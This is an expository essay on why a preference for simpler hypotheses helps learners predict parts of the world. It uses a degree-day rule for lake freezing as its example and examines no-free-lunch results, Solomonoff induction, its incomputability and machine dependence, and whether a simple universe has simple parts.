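# Why simplicity bias works for learning about parts of the world

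## The question and the terms it needs

Simplicity bias is a learner's tendency to choose simpler hypotheses among those that fit the data about equally well. Scientists from Newton to Einstein have recommended some form of it, long known as Occam's razor, and most machine learning textbooks mention it. The preference usually works, but why it works is much less clear, especially for the tasks that make up most learning, in which the learner deals with only one part of the world, such as a set of photographs, the patients of one hospital, or a lake.

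Take the lake. In hard winters some of the lakes on the Swiss plateau freeze over, and MeteoSwiss' *Frozen lakes*, a page from the national weather service, gives a rule for when. Take every day with a mean air temperature below freezing and add up the degrees, so that a day at −5 °C contributes 5 "freezing degree days". Each lake has its own total at which it freezes. Deep lakes need more, because the whole body of water has to cool to about 4 °C before the surface can get any colder. Toffolon, Cortese and Bouffard (2021), in *SELF v1.0*, write the sum as

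D = −Σ min{0, T(day i)},

where T is the day's mean air temperature. The rule is one line of arithmetic plus one number per lake.

People who use a degree-day rule don't know the full state of the lake, let alone the universe. Ice also depends on the heat left over from summer, on sunlight entering the water, and on wind, which stirs the surface layer and delays freezing. Detailed hydrodynamic models include all this, but they need many measurements taken near the lake. Degree-day rules don't need them because, as Toffolon and colleagues point out, they assume that the other influences either vary little from year to year compared with air temperature or vary along with it. This assumption sometimes fails. The Greifensee, near Zurich, froze at around 100 degree days one year, but in another year 200 were not enough. MeteoSwiss still calls the method "simple and effective".

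Anyone with the same records could build a far more elaborate rule that matches every past winter perfectly, by setting a separate threshold for every pattern of weekdays on which frost fell. Almost everyone would expect that rule to do worse next winter. What justifies that expectation?

The best-known theoretical answer is Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs and gives shorter programs more weight. People often read it as a claim about the program that generates the whole universe, but that is an indirect way to justify predictions about a lake. An exchange on the forum LessWrong in September 2025 illustrates the difficulty. In a post on the 26th subtitled "Metaphysical Justifications", Thane Ruthenis, who works on the theory of idealised agents, argued among other things that a universe with stable higher-level patterns, such as chemistry or economics,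 has a shorter description than one without. A commenter doubted this because, if the lowest-level laws are simple enough, the laws and the starting conditions already generate the whole history, and describing the higher levels saves nothing. The commenter would rather defend simplicity with frequentist arguments, which concern how often a method errs, "because they explain why it works even on small parts of the universe".

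When Ruthenis asked for more, the commenter explained that if past and future cases come from the same source in the same way, one can bound the difference between a rule's error so far and its later error using only the rule's complexity and the number of data points. The bound does not depend on whether the rule is true. But the commenter thought the same-source assumption "really sucks" and wanted a weaker one, since people constantly trust rough rules of thumb based only on a good track record. The degree-day rule is one of these rules of thumb.

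### Terms

A *hypothesis* is a definite rule that gives a prediction for every possible input. "The lake freezes once the total passes 150" is a hypothesis. "Cold winters tend to bring ice" is too vague to be one, because it gives no definite prediction for most winters. A *prior* is the set of weights a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. *Inductive bias* is a broader term for whatever makes a learner prefer some hypotheses to others before the data settle which is right, and many learners have one without having an explicit prior.

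*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis in a code fixed in advance. If the code could be chosen after seeing the data, anyone could invent one in which a favourite rule takes a single bit. *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. No procedure can compute it in general, so people use computable substitutes in practice. Both measures depend on the choice of language. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that an equation that is short in one coordinate system may be long in another. Some arguments for simplicity depend on how much this choice matters.

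Both also measure only one kind of simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes the conciseness of a theory's principles from the number of kinds of things the theory postulates. Description length measures conciseness. A theory that is simpler in one sense is often less simple in the other. For example, astronomers who postulated Neptune added an object to the solar system but kept the laws of planetary motion short.

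*Generalization* is accuracy on cases that were not in the training data. Most theorems about it rest on the *i.i.d. assumption* that training cases and future cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of later cases. *Distributional Shifts*, a LessWrong page, notes that theorists prove generalization under the i.i.d. assumption, while people who say in practice that a model generalizes well usually mean that it copes with somewhat different data.

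Lake ice is a real example. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Researchers Identify Nonlinear Process of Northern Hemisphere Lake Ice Loss* (2026) describes a study of 724 lakes between 2000 and 2022. Below average winter temperature thresholds of −13.7 °C to −6.8 °C, ice cover shrank gradually as winters warmed. Above those thresholds, the timing of the ice could become up to 22 times as sensitive to temperature. A straight line fitted to the cold winters would be short and accurate on its own data, but badly wrong about warmer winters. For other lakes, the record contains only one outcome. Sharma, Blagrave and colleagues (2019), in *Widespread loss of lake ice around the Northern Hemisphere*, estimated that 14,800 lakes freeze only in some winters, and that 2 °C of warming would raise the number to 35,300. Many of the additional lakes have frozen every year so far, so the rule "it always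 freezes" fits their past perfectly.

### Seven inputs and one output

The possible hypotheses about a real lake are hard to count exactly, so a simpler example helps. A Boolean function of 7 inputs takes seven yes-or-no answers and returns one. The inputs could be seven facts about a winter (frost before December, a windy January and so on), and the output could be whether the lake froze. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs. A hypothesis specifies the output for each of them, so there are 2^128 hypotheses, about 3 × 10^38. Researchers also use this system to study neural networks, for instance in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018).

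A table of 128 bits, one per input, describes any of these functions, but some have much shorter descriptions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) measures the complexity of a function by the number of binary connectives, such as "and" and "or", in the shortest formula for it. "Copy the third input" needs none, and "the first and the third" needs one. Few functions have a description much shorter than the table, because there are few short strings. Fewer than 2^118 strings have under 118 bits, so fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the table.

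Now suppose a learner sees the correct outputs for 64 of the inputs and has to predict the other 64. About 18 billion billion functions (2^64) agree with the training data. Flipping the outputs of any one of them on every unseen input gives another function that also agrees. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so it makes the same predictions, and if it gets 90% of the unseen inputs right for the first function, it gets 10% right for the flipped one. All 2^64 functions fall into such pairs, so the learner's average accuracy on the unseen inputs is exactly 50%. The same holds for every other set of training labels.

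The argument does not depend on what the learner does. A learner that picks the shortest formula consistent with the data averages 50% accuracy on unseen inputs, and so does one that picks the longest or one that tosses a coin. This is the *no-free-lunch* result for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a version in one line, showing that if all functions are equally likely, the training data do not change the probability that an unseen input has a given label. The result covers only unseen inputs because, as *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains, the ability to reproduce the training set is typically of no interest and including it could make the results misleading.

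Some take this result to show that no general-purpose learning method exists and that people should build methods for particular domains instead. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out that the result depends on averaging over every possibility as if all were equally likely, which is itself a prior, and one under which learning is impossible. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the world plainly has structure, and that a general bias towards structured environments is enough to make learning work, without specifying which structure.

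That reply seems right. Functions with no description shorter than the table of their values dominate the average, and nobody has a reason to think that winters or photographs behave like those functions. But accepting the reply means granting that no one can derive better-than-chance accuracy on unseen cases from a preference for short rules alone. A defender of simplicity has to either make a claim about which functions turn up in practice or promise something weaker than accuracy.

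### Three claims

Defences of simplicity often run together three claims that need different support:

1. The truth claim: simpler hypotheses are likelier to be true.
2. The reliability claim: the training error of simpler hypotheses is a better guide to their future error.
3. The success claim: learners that prefer simplicity do well on the tasks people actually meet.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that "simplicity is evidence for truth" is an ultimate principle, known without experience. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports no serious foundation for this belief, however one defines simplicity, and *Occam's Razor* (2016), a statistician's online notebook, calls it "flat-out contradicted by experience". The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that appeals to parsimony can be reasonable but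 always depend on background knowledge about the subject.

A more basic problem for the truth claim is that the lake's degree-day rule is false. Its users know this, since the rule has no term for wind, so it can't be worth using because it is probably true. On his blog, Gelman (2005) quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald making the general point that preferring simple models may be a good strategy when samples are small, even if very complex machinery generates the data. Simpler rules might still be more likely to be *nearly* true, or to predict well, but that is a different claim and needs its own argument.

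The reliability claim is weaker, because it can hold even when simple rules don't improve accuracy. Suppose a coin toss sets the toy's target value for each of the 128 inputs, so that there is nothing to learn. One learner may use only 16 rules: always yes, always no, copy one of the input bits, or reverse one of them. With 64 training cases, its best rule will typically match about 60% of them by luck. A second learner memorises all 64 and fills in the rest of its table at random. Both average 50% error on the unseen inputs, but the first learner's training error of about 40% is much closer to that figure than the second learner's training error of zero.

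Tom Sterkenburg builds a philosophical defence on this feature in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026). He argues, without assuming that the truth is simple, that a learner who wants "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantees has to trade some fit for simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) agrees that such norms need no assumption about the world. It adds that the bounds behind them are worst-case and therefore loose, and that engineers do not use them directly when designing algorithms. It also sees a stark contrast between these norms and the razor that comes out of research on benign overfitting, where models fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well.

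The success claim is about the fit between learners and tasks. The coin-toss world refutes it but doesn't affect the reliability claim. The success claim also doesn't follow from the truth claim, because the universe might run on a short program and still contain lakes, patients and photographs that no short rule predicts. Short rules can also succeed when they are false, as the degree-day rule mostly does.

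Each of the four accounts of why simplicity helps supports one or more of these claims. Solomonoff induction supports the truth claim, or the closest claim about prediction, by starting from a prior on which shorter programs are more likely to be the source of the data. Frequentist guarantees support the reliability claim, under the i.i.d. assumption, by limiting the gap between training error and future error when the learner chooses among few hypotheses or ones with short descriptions. The third account combines PAC-Bayes bounds, which extend the reliability claim to learners that spread their weight over many hypotheses, with Bayesian model comparison, which supports the conditional truth claim that a model making a narrow range of predictions gains probability over a flexible one if those predictions are correct. The empirical account supports the success claim with measurements showing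 that neural networks favour simple functions before any training, together with the premise that real tasks are simple in a matching way. It needs this premise because the 7-input network in the 2018 experiments did not generalize well when the target function was complex.

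## Solomonoff induction and the case for simplicity

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced his method in the 1960s to predict the next bit in a sequence. A learner sees the bits one at a time and, before each one, gives the probability that it will be a 1. This task covers many kinds of prediction because bits can represent almost any data. A lake's record could have one bit per winter, 1 if the lake froze and 0 if not, or it could also include every daily temperature.

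### A machine fed with coin tosses

The construction starts with a universal machine that reads its input bits in order and writes its output bits in order, without going back to change any. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, asks what such a machine would write if its input came from tossing a fair coin. Any particular string of 10 bits comes up with probability 2^−10, so a 10-bit program has one chance in 1,024 of running. Adding up these chances gives the probability that the output begins with a sequence x:

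M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where p runs over the programs that make the machine write x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (The sum leaves out programs that merely add bits to one already in it.) The predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the share of the total that belongs to programs continuing with a 1.

Suppose only three programs fit the data so far: one of 10 bits that continues with a 1, and two of 12 bits that continue with a 0. They contribute 4/4096, 1/4096 and 1/4096, so the method assigns a probability of 4/6, or two-thirds, to a 1. On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs fit any data, but they are weighted in the same way. Some of them stop producing output after matching the data, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, and Solomonoff suggested rescaling them to add up to one.

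How much of the total comes from the shortest program? Leonid Levin's *coding theorem* answers this for a closely related quantity, the probability m(x) that the machine writes exactly x and then halts. Leuenberger (2025), in *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor; Upgrading Theoretical Physicists' Methodology*, states it as

2^−K(x) ≤ m(x) < 2^(−K(x) + c),

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x and the constant c depends on the machine but not on x. The left half is easy, because the shortest program for x contributes 2^−K(x) by itself. The right half is harder to prove. It says that all the longer programs for x, though there are infinitely many, raise the total by no more than a fixed factor. So if one sequence has a shortest program 100 bits longer than another's, random tosses produce it about 2^100 times less often, give or take that factor. For M(x), which only requires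 the output to begin with x, the match with the shortest program is slightly looser, as Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out.

### The same predictor as a weighted mixture

Another way to build the method is to list predictors and average them. Each predictor i gives some probability μ_i(x) to every finite sequence x, and each gets a positive weight w_i, with the weights adding up to at most one. The mixture is

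ξ(x) = Σ w_i μ_i(x).

After each new bit, the learner multiplies every predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the bit, then rescales the weights. Predictors that keep giving low probability to the observed bits soon have little influence.

This is the coin-toss construction in another form. The first few tosses may spell out the code of some other machine, which the universal machine then imitates, using the remaining tosses as that machine's random input. A machine with a 20-bit code therefore has a weight of 2^−20. Sterkenburg bases his criticism on a 2013 theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, which shows that the two constructions give exactly the same class of predictors. The theorem requires the list to include every predictor whose sequence probabilities a machine can approximate from below, even if the machine can't compute how close its approximations are.

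An entry on the list can be read as a rule for making predictions or as a description of a world. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue on a website of mathematical explanations, uses Laplace's rule of succession as its example. After M ones and N zeros, the rule gives a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) that the next bit is a 1. Someone could use this as a rule of thumb without any view about where the bits come from. It also describes a world in which a ball rolls to a random place on a billiard table and each later ball lands to its left or right. The arguments below differ in which reading they need.

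### What the mixture guarantees

The main guarantee rests on an inequality with a one-line proof. The mixture's probability for x is a sum of terms, none of them negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ w_i μ_i(x).

Theorists say that the mixture *dominates* every predictor on its list. To see what this is worth, suppose that a predictor giving probability p to the bit that actually comes suffers a *log loss* of −log₂ p bits. Saying 1/2 costs one bit, saying 1/4 costs two, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. A predictor's probabilities for successive bits multiply to give its probability for the whole sequence, so its total loss on x is −log₂ μ_i(x). Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

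−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ_i(x) − log₂ w_i.

So the mixture's total loss exceeds predictor i's by at most −log₂ w_i. If the predictor has a weight of 2^−500, the extra loss is at most 500 bits, however long the sequence is. Over a million predictions, that is at most 0.0005 bits each on average. Arbital applies this to a newborn baby, treating the instructions that wire the brain as a 75-megabyte program. The baby may start with a great deal of knowledge that the mixture lacks, but its total advantage is at most 75 megabytes of log loss, and a video camera supplies that much data very quickly.

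A lake provides only one observation per winter. Suppose a version of the degree-day rule gives 90% to the outcome it favours and is right in nine winters out of ten. It loses about 0.47 bits per winter, while always predicting 50% loses 1 bit. If the rule has a weight of 2^−500, the bound for this rule guarantees that the mixture beats always predicting 50% only after about 940 winters. The mixture might do better much sooner, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

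A second bound applies when the data come from a source μ on the list, with weight w. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives −½ ln w as the limit on the expected sum, over all steps, of the squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true one. For a weight of 2^−500 that is about 173, however long the sequence, so the mixture can be off by 0.1 or more at no more than about 17,300 steps on average. Because the expected sum is finite, the mixture's predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability 1. For a sequence with no randomness, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* adds that the mixture gives the wrong bit at step t a probability below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

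*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls the squared-error bound the key result justifying the method "for long sequences of low complexity". Both conditions matter here because a few decades of lake ice records are not a long sequence, and nothing so far shows that the process that generates the ice has low complexity.

### The argument from a computable universe

The Church–Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed steps. The *physical* Church–Turing thesis makes a much bolder claim, that nature itself is computable, so that a machine could in principle calculate what any physical system will do, or the probabilities if the system is random. With this thesis, the guarantees above turn into an argument for simplicity:

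1. Physics is computable, so a learner's observations come from a computable source.
2. The Solomonoff mixture converges on every computable source.
3. The mixture favours short programs.
4. So favouring short programs leads to correct predictions.

People who say that Solomonoff induction justifies Occam's razor usually have this argument in mind. Its advocates can be very confident. For example, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the problem of the unknown environment "solved for all problems of inductive type".

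The evidence for premise 1 is thin. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who says that nature, as far as he knows, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Computability is an idea about what people and machines can work out, and Sterkenburg finds that decades of debate have produced no good reason to impose it on the world. The premise may be stronger than necessary, since *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the mixture may converge even on some incomputable sources. But the argument requires a guarantee that it converges on whichever source we live in.

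Convergence might be slow even in a computable universe. The bounds depend on the weight of the source that generates the learner's observations, and a program for that source has to pick out the learner's part of the universe as well as state the universe's laws. Defenders of the method usually recommend giving it far more data than a narrow question seems to need. In Arbital's dialogue, the sceptic suggests using a yearly record of invasions to predict whether Canada will invade the United States. The defender objects that the mixture should be given everything the learner has seen, down to the blue pixels of the sky. This makes the sequence long, but it no longer treats the question as one about a part of the world.

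### Matching every predictor on the list

The proof of the log-loss bound assumes nothing about where x comes from, so the bound holds for every sequence, including one that no machine could generate. This allows a more modest reading of Solomonoff induction, in which the list contains ways of predicting rather than possible worlds. The mixture does nearly as well as the best of them, whatever the world is like. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does.

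This reading has a clear advantage for a lake. The degree-day rule is false, so a theorem about finding the true source doesn't directly support it, but the log-loss bound still applies. If the rule keeps predicting well, the mixture will predict nearly as well, with the extra loss limited by the rule's prior weight. The bound gives no useful guarantee if no rule on the list predicts well.

The modest reading no longer gives a reason to expect short rules to do well. It also needs a justification for including only computable predictors in the list. The natural one is that people can't use any others, but that would also rule out the mixture itself, which is not computable.

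### Putnam's proof

Solomonoff induction is not computable, for reasons the philosopher Hilary Putnam worked out in 1963 while criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. Putnam wanted a universal method to be computable and to eventually pick up every computable pattern, but he proved that no method can do both.

Sterkenburg gives a short form of the proof, which constructs a sequence to defeat any given computable predictor. If the predictor gives a 1 a probability of more than one half, the next bit is a 0, and otherwise it is a 1. The predictor therefore always gives the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit per step. But the sequence is computable, because running the predictor generates it. Some other computable predictor therefore gets every bit right and loses nothing, so the gap between their total losses grows without limit.

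Solomonoff's method avoids this contradiction only by being incomputable. Levin tried to come as close to computability as possible. He widened the list to everything that a machine can approximate from below, which gave him a mixture that belongs to its own list, as a mixture of fully computable predictors cannot. But a machine can approximate the mixture from below only for the probabilities of whole sequences. A prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, M(x1)/M(x), and a machine can't in general approximate that ratio from below.

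Sterkenburg proves this with a variation on Putnam's construction. Suppose a machine could approximate the mixture's predictions from below. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the machine finds that the predicted probability of another 1 exceeds one half, writing a 0, and repeating the process. Each run of 1s must end, because an endless run is a computable pattern that the mixture would learn to predict. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the mixture gives every 0 in it a probability below one half, which contradicts its convergence on computable sequences. The best a machine can do is produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right prediction, without any sign of whether the next guess will be better or worse than the last.

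So anyone who wants to use the method has to stop the calculation at some point. If they follow a computable rule for when to stop, they have a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it.

### Which universal machine?

There are infinitely many universal machines, and a program that is short on one may be long on another. The standard reply is the *invariance theorem*. Since one universal machine U can imitate another, V, after reading some fixed set of instructions, any program for V becomes a program for U once those instructions go in front. If they take c bits, then

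K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x.

The same inequality holds in the other direction with a different constant. As a sequence grows, the difference between the two complexities per bit shrinks to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that changing the machine shifts the mixture's error bound only by a constant, and that the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine.

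However, the theorem puts no limit on c. For any finite record, someone can design a universal machine on which a program for that record is as short as they like. Two Solomonoff predictors built on different machines will, with probability 1, eventually agree on data from a computable source, but Sterkenburg notes that for every such pair there are some sequences on which they never come to agree. Solomonoff long considered the dependence on the machine a serious flaw and looked for an objective way to choose one. Sterkenburg reports that in his later writings Solomonoff gave up the search and treated the choice as a form of prior information.

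Arbital's more practical reply is that a machine must be extremely contrived to distort predictions for long. For example, a machine might have a one-bit code for the foolish rule "the next bit is a 1 with probability 99%" and a 200-bit code for Laplace's rule. If half the observed bits are 0s, the foolish rule loses about two bits per observation on average relative to Laplace's rule, so Laplace's rule overtakes it after roughly 100 observations, or less than two seconds at 60 observations a second. To keep the foolish rule ahead for long, a machine would need extremely long codes for every sensible alternative too, and nobody could present such a machine as a natural choice.

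This is a good answer for a robot with a camera, but a learner that gets one observation per winter needs a century to collect the same hundred. For most parts of the world, data are scarce enough that a 200-bit difference between two reasonable machines could determine the prediction.

Leuenberger tries to limit the choice of machine. He proposes the untyped lambda calculus, a tiny programming language whose only operation is a form of cutting and pasting, and says common sense is enough to see that it is extremely simple. His reason for wanting a simple language doesn't presuppose Occam's razor. In a language with large built-in libraries, a complicated model could have a short code because most of it was already in the library. This is a fair reason to reject such languages, but it still leaves several minimal ones. The programs that let these languages simulate one another have some length,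 which matters when the competing hypotheses are also short.

### Neth's dilemma

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth shows that defenders can't combine their replies to these two problems. Their reply to the first is that the choice of machine doesn't matter because all the mixtures converge in the long run. Their reply to the second is that incomputability doesn't matter because computable methods can approximate the mixture. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) says they can do so "increasingly well". But no computable approximation has the mixture's long-run behaviour, so anyone who relies on approximations can't use convergence to argue that the choice of machine doesn't matter.

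*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a very close approximation to the Solomonoff mixture can still predict far worse than the exact mixture in some environments. The proof constructs a predictor whose predictions are spoiled only after certain opening sequences. These openings are very rare under the mixture, so the predictor is almost perfect when measured on data drawn from the mixture, but they are certain to occur in one particular environment. The exact mixture's total squared error grows at most in proportion to that environment's Kolmogorov complexity, while the approximation's can grow exponentially with it, so each additional bit of complexity may double the error.

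Sterkenburg raises a further difficulty for the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction. For any computable predictor at all, someone can choose a universal machine and a cutoff on which that predictor counts as an approximation. The advice therefore excludes nothing until someone has argued for a particular machine, and such an argument looks very much like an argument for a particular inductive bias. (He makes the same complaint about attempts to explain neural networks in this way.)

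Leuenberger answers the worry about incomputability differently. Few sequences have programs much shorter than themselves, and by the same counting argument, a known program for some data is unlikely to have a much shorter equivalent. So a scientist comparing two models can write both as programs and use the lengths of the shortest versions anyone has found. If supporters of the longer model believe a much shorter version exists, it's up to them to produce it. This seems a sensible way to compare two existing models. But it doesn't resolve the worry for the argument that assumes a computable universe, because the convergence theorem applies to the full mixture, not to a comparison between two known programs.

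### Does simplicity do any of the work?

The objections so far concern whether anyone can use the method, but Sterkenburg has one that would apply even if they could. Premises 2 and 3 of the argument are both true of the mixture, but the proof of premise 2 doesn't use premise 3.

He shows this by rewriting the argument in terms of the weighted average. In the sense that holds for every choice of machine, the mixture favours simplicity only in that it gives positive weight to every source a machine can approximate from below. It is reliable in that it converges if the data come from one of those sources. The argument therefore amounts to the claim that a predictor which assumes a source of this kind succeeds when the source is of this kind. Any weighted average over a countable list has the same property for the sources on its list. The mixture is reliable because of dominance, which requires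 only that each weight be greater than zero.

The weights can be very strange without affecting convergence. If the universal machine's input comes from tosses of a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, rather than a fair coin, a program's probability depends on how many 1s it contains. A long program full of 1s can then be more probable than a short one full of 0s. Sterkenburg explains that feeding biased tosses to all the universal machines gives the same class of predictors as feeding them fair ones. So any predictor with a natural description in terms of short programs also has a description in which length has no special role.

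In one sense, every prior over the infinite set of programs has to favour simplicity. At most 100 programs can each have 1% or more of the total weight, so beyond some length every program must have less than that. The defender in Arbital's dialogue offers this as a proof of Occam's razor. The sceptic replies that the proof works for any way of counting complications, so it does not depend on the lengths of computer programs. The proof also allows a prior to give more weight to longer programs up to a billion bits, as long as the weights fall after that.

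I think Sterkenburg is right about convergence, but the weights affect how quickly it happens. The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most −log₂ w_i bits, so a learner that gives short rules large weights will catch up quickly if the rules that predict well are short, and slowly if they are long. On a record of 50 winters, this speed may be the only benefit that matters. But it depends on short rules predicting well in the task at hand. No theorem about the mixture guarantees that, and neither does the computability of physics, since a computable process can require an enormous program.

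### One program, one vote

Leuenberger accepts that the argument from convergence is circular and offers a replacement. He also drops the assumption that the universe is computable and assumes only that scientific models are, because others can check a model only if it consists of instructions they can follow. He first criticises another common argument, which treats the coding theorem as a proof of Occam's razor. Coin-toss weights favour short programs from the start, so it's no surprise if the result favours them too.

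To remove this advantage he gives every program the same length. Fix some enormous n and consider all the programs of exactly n bits that reproduce the observations so far and then predict something further. (They must be self-delimiting, meaning that each one fixes where it ends.) Each gets one vote. Leuenberger proves that the number of programs voting for a complete output x is

2^(n − K(x) − K(n) ± c),

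provided that n is large enough and doesn't itself encode information about the answer. The term K(n) is the same for all the competing predictions and cancels, so the votes go overwhelmingly to whichever prediction has the shortest program, if the difference in length is large compared with the constant.

The reason is that long programs can consist mostly of padding. A padded program starts with a fixed instruction that says "run the next program, then ignore everything up to bit n". Next come the shortest program for x and the shortest program for the number n, and any bits can fill the remaining space. Each way of filling it gives a different n-bit program with the same output. If one output's shortest program is 30 bits shorter than another's, it leaves 30 more bits to fill, and so has 2^30, or about a billion, times as many padded copies. The harder part of the proof shows that other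 kinds of long program can't outnumber these copies by more than a constant factor.

That constant is a problem in practice. Leuenberger thinks it is probably in the hundreds of bits, so if the shortest programs for two predictions differ by 30 bits, the theorem doesn't determine which is more likely. He responds that since nobody knows the errors hidden in the constant, one should expect them to be the same for both predictions, so they cancel on average. He also considers the objection that if each error is equally likely to be +100 or −100 bits, there is a 25% chance that the errors turn a 30-bit advantage into a 170-bit disadvantage. He answers that even then the other prediction need not be likely, because there may be possibilities besides these two. But when the question is whether a lake will freeze, there are only two possibilities, so the objection seems to stand.

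Even if the constants were negligible, the case for simplicity would depend on whether programs or functions get equal weight. Leuenberger defends equal weight for programs as a matter of impartiality, one of five assumptions he lists. But giving equal weight to all 2^128 functions in the 7-input example was also impartial, and it made learning impossible. Equal weight for programs creates a strong preference for simplicity because a function with a short program has a vast number of padded copies, which are counted separately although they all make the same predictions. Counting each function once removes that preference, and impartiality alone doesn't determine which to count.

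## Whether a simple universe has simple parts

A part can need a much longer description than the whole. If physicists found a short program that generates the whole history of the universe, that would not guarantee a short rule for when one lake freezes, even though the program generates the lake along with everything else.

### The cost of locating a part

A few lines of code can print every string of 1,000 bits by counting in binary from a thousand 0s to a thousand 1s. But to pick one particular string out of this list, you have to give its position, and writing down a position among 2^1000 takes about 1,000 bits. As with the 7-input functions, few strings have a description much shorter than themselves.

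In general,

K(part) ≤ K(whole) + L + c,

where L is the length of the shortest instructions for finding the part in the whole, and c is a small constant for joining the two programs. The proof is to run the program for the whole and then follow the instructions. For the list of strings, K(whole) is tiny and L is about 1,000 bits. So a simple whole guarantees simplicity only for the parts that are easy to find.

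Physics has similar cases. *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* points out that a few equations specify the set of all perfect-fluid solutions to Einstein's field equations, while a typical solution requires vast amounts of initial data. The paper counts this in favour of theories with many worlds, since the collection is simpler than its members. In reply to a similar argument by the physicist Max Tegmark, *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* holds that physics deals only with the information observers perceive in their own branch of such a collection. That seems right for a lake, because a forecaster needs to know about this lake, not all possible ones.

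In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2009) takes the problem to its extreme by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one endless row. The row contains every finite string, including a complete recording of our universe if finitely many bits can encode one. The rule that generates the row is an extremely short theory of everything, but nobody can use it to predict anything without knowing our location in the row, which takes as many bits to state as the recording itself. Hutter therefore chooses, among theories that fit the observations, the one with the smallest total length for the initial conditions, the laws of change and the observer's location.

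An object's address within our universe can be short. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so 75 bits are enough to specify the Sun. Another 3 bits specify the Earth among eight planets, and 33 bits specify one person among seven billion. He guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take around 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and perhaps only a tenth of that with better coding. If describing a lake took only the laws of physics and an address, the lake would be hardly more complex than physics.

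But these figures leave out random events. Quantum theory gives only probabilities, so a full description must also record which outcomes occurred, and Hutter calls these additions "huge". An address locates the lake but doesn't determine its weather over the last fifty winters. The instructions must also define "lake" and "ice" in terms of particles, because that is what the program's output describes.

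Hutter also offers a proof of Occam's razor. He assumes that we live in a randomly chosen computable universe, with every program up to some large length equally likely. He then uses a counting argument much like Leuenberger's to show that the most probable future is the one with the shortest program. To keep the proof simple, he assumes an observer who sees the entire universe. His conclusion is therefore about the simplest universe that fits everything, and it doesn't cover someone who has only a thermometer and a list of freezing dates.

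### Simple parts of a complicated world

A complex whole can also have predictable parts. Suppose every odd-numbered bit of a sequence is arbitrary and every even-numbered bit copies the one before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11. The whole sequence may have no short description, yet a one-line rule predicts every even-numbered bit. Many practical tasks resemble this. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) points out that a classifier needs the labels to be structured given the inputs, but the inputs themselves can be unstructured.

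If the odd bits came from a fair coin, the sequence would still have a computable source, and the convergence theorem for the Solomonoff mixture would cover it. Lattimore and colleagues study the harder case in which those bits can be anything. They prove that the mixture still learns to predict the copied bits, or any other computable pattern of this kind, if it is rescaled as Solomonoff suggested. Without the rescaling, it can fail on very simple patterns.

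Learning may be slow, however. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) compares predicting a whole computable sequence with predicting copied bits in an arbitrary sequence. In the first case, if the sequence has a description of k bits, the mixture's errors add up to at most about k ln 2, which is about 14 for a 20-bit description. In the second, the error still approaches zero, but the sum of the errors can be infinite. Raising each error to any power above 1 makes the sum finite, though the paper's upper bound on that sum grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program.

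Rules about lakes usually give only a probability, such as a 90% chance of ice after a cold December. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) extends the result to probabilistic rules like this, but only for a predictor that can consult an idealised oracle. It is still unknown whether the result holds for the ordinary mixture.

Not every simple part of a complicated world is useful for prediction. Hutter notes that an endless series of coin tosses contains every finite pattern infinitely often, so it includes long stretches of perfect order. Someone who found such a stretch would have no reason to expect the order to continue. The copying rule is useful for prediction because it holds throughout the sequence.

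### Do higher levels save any bits?

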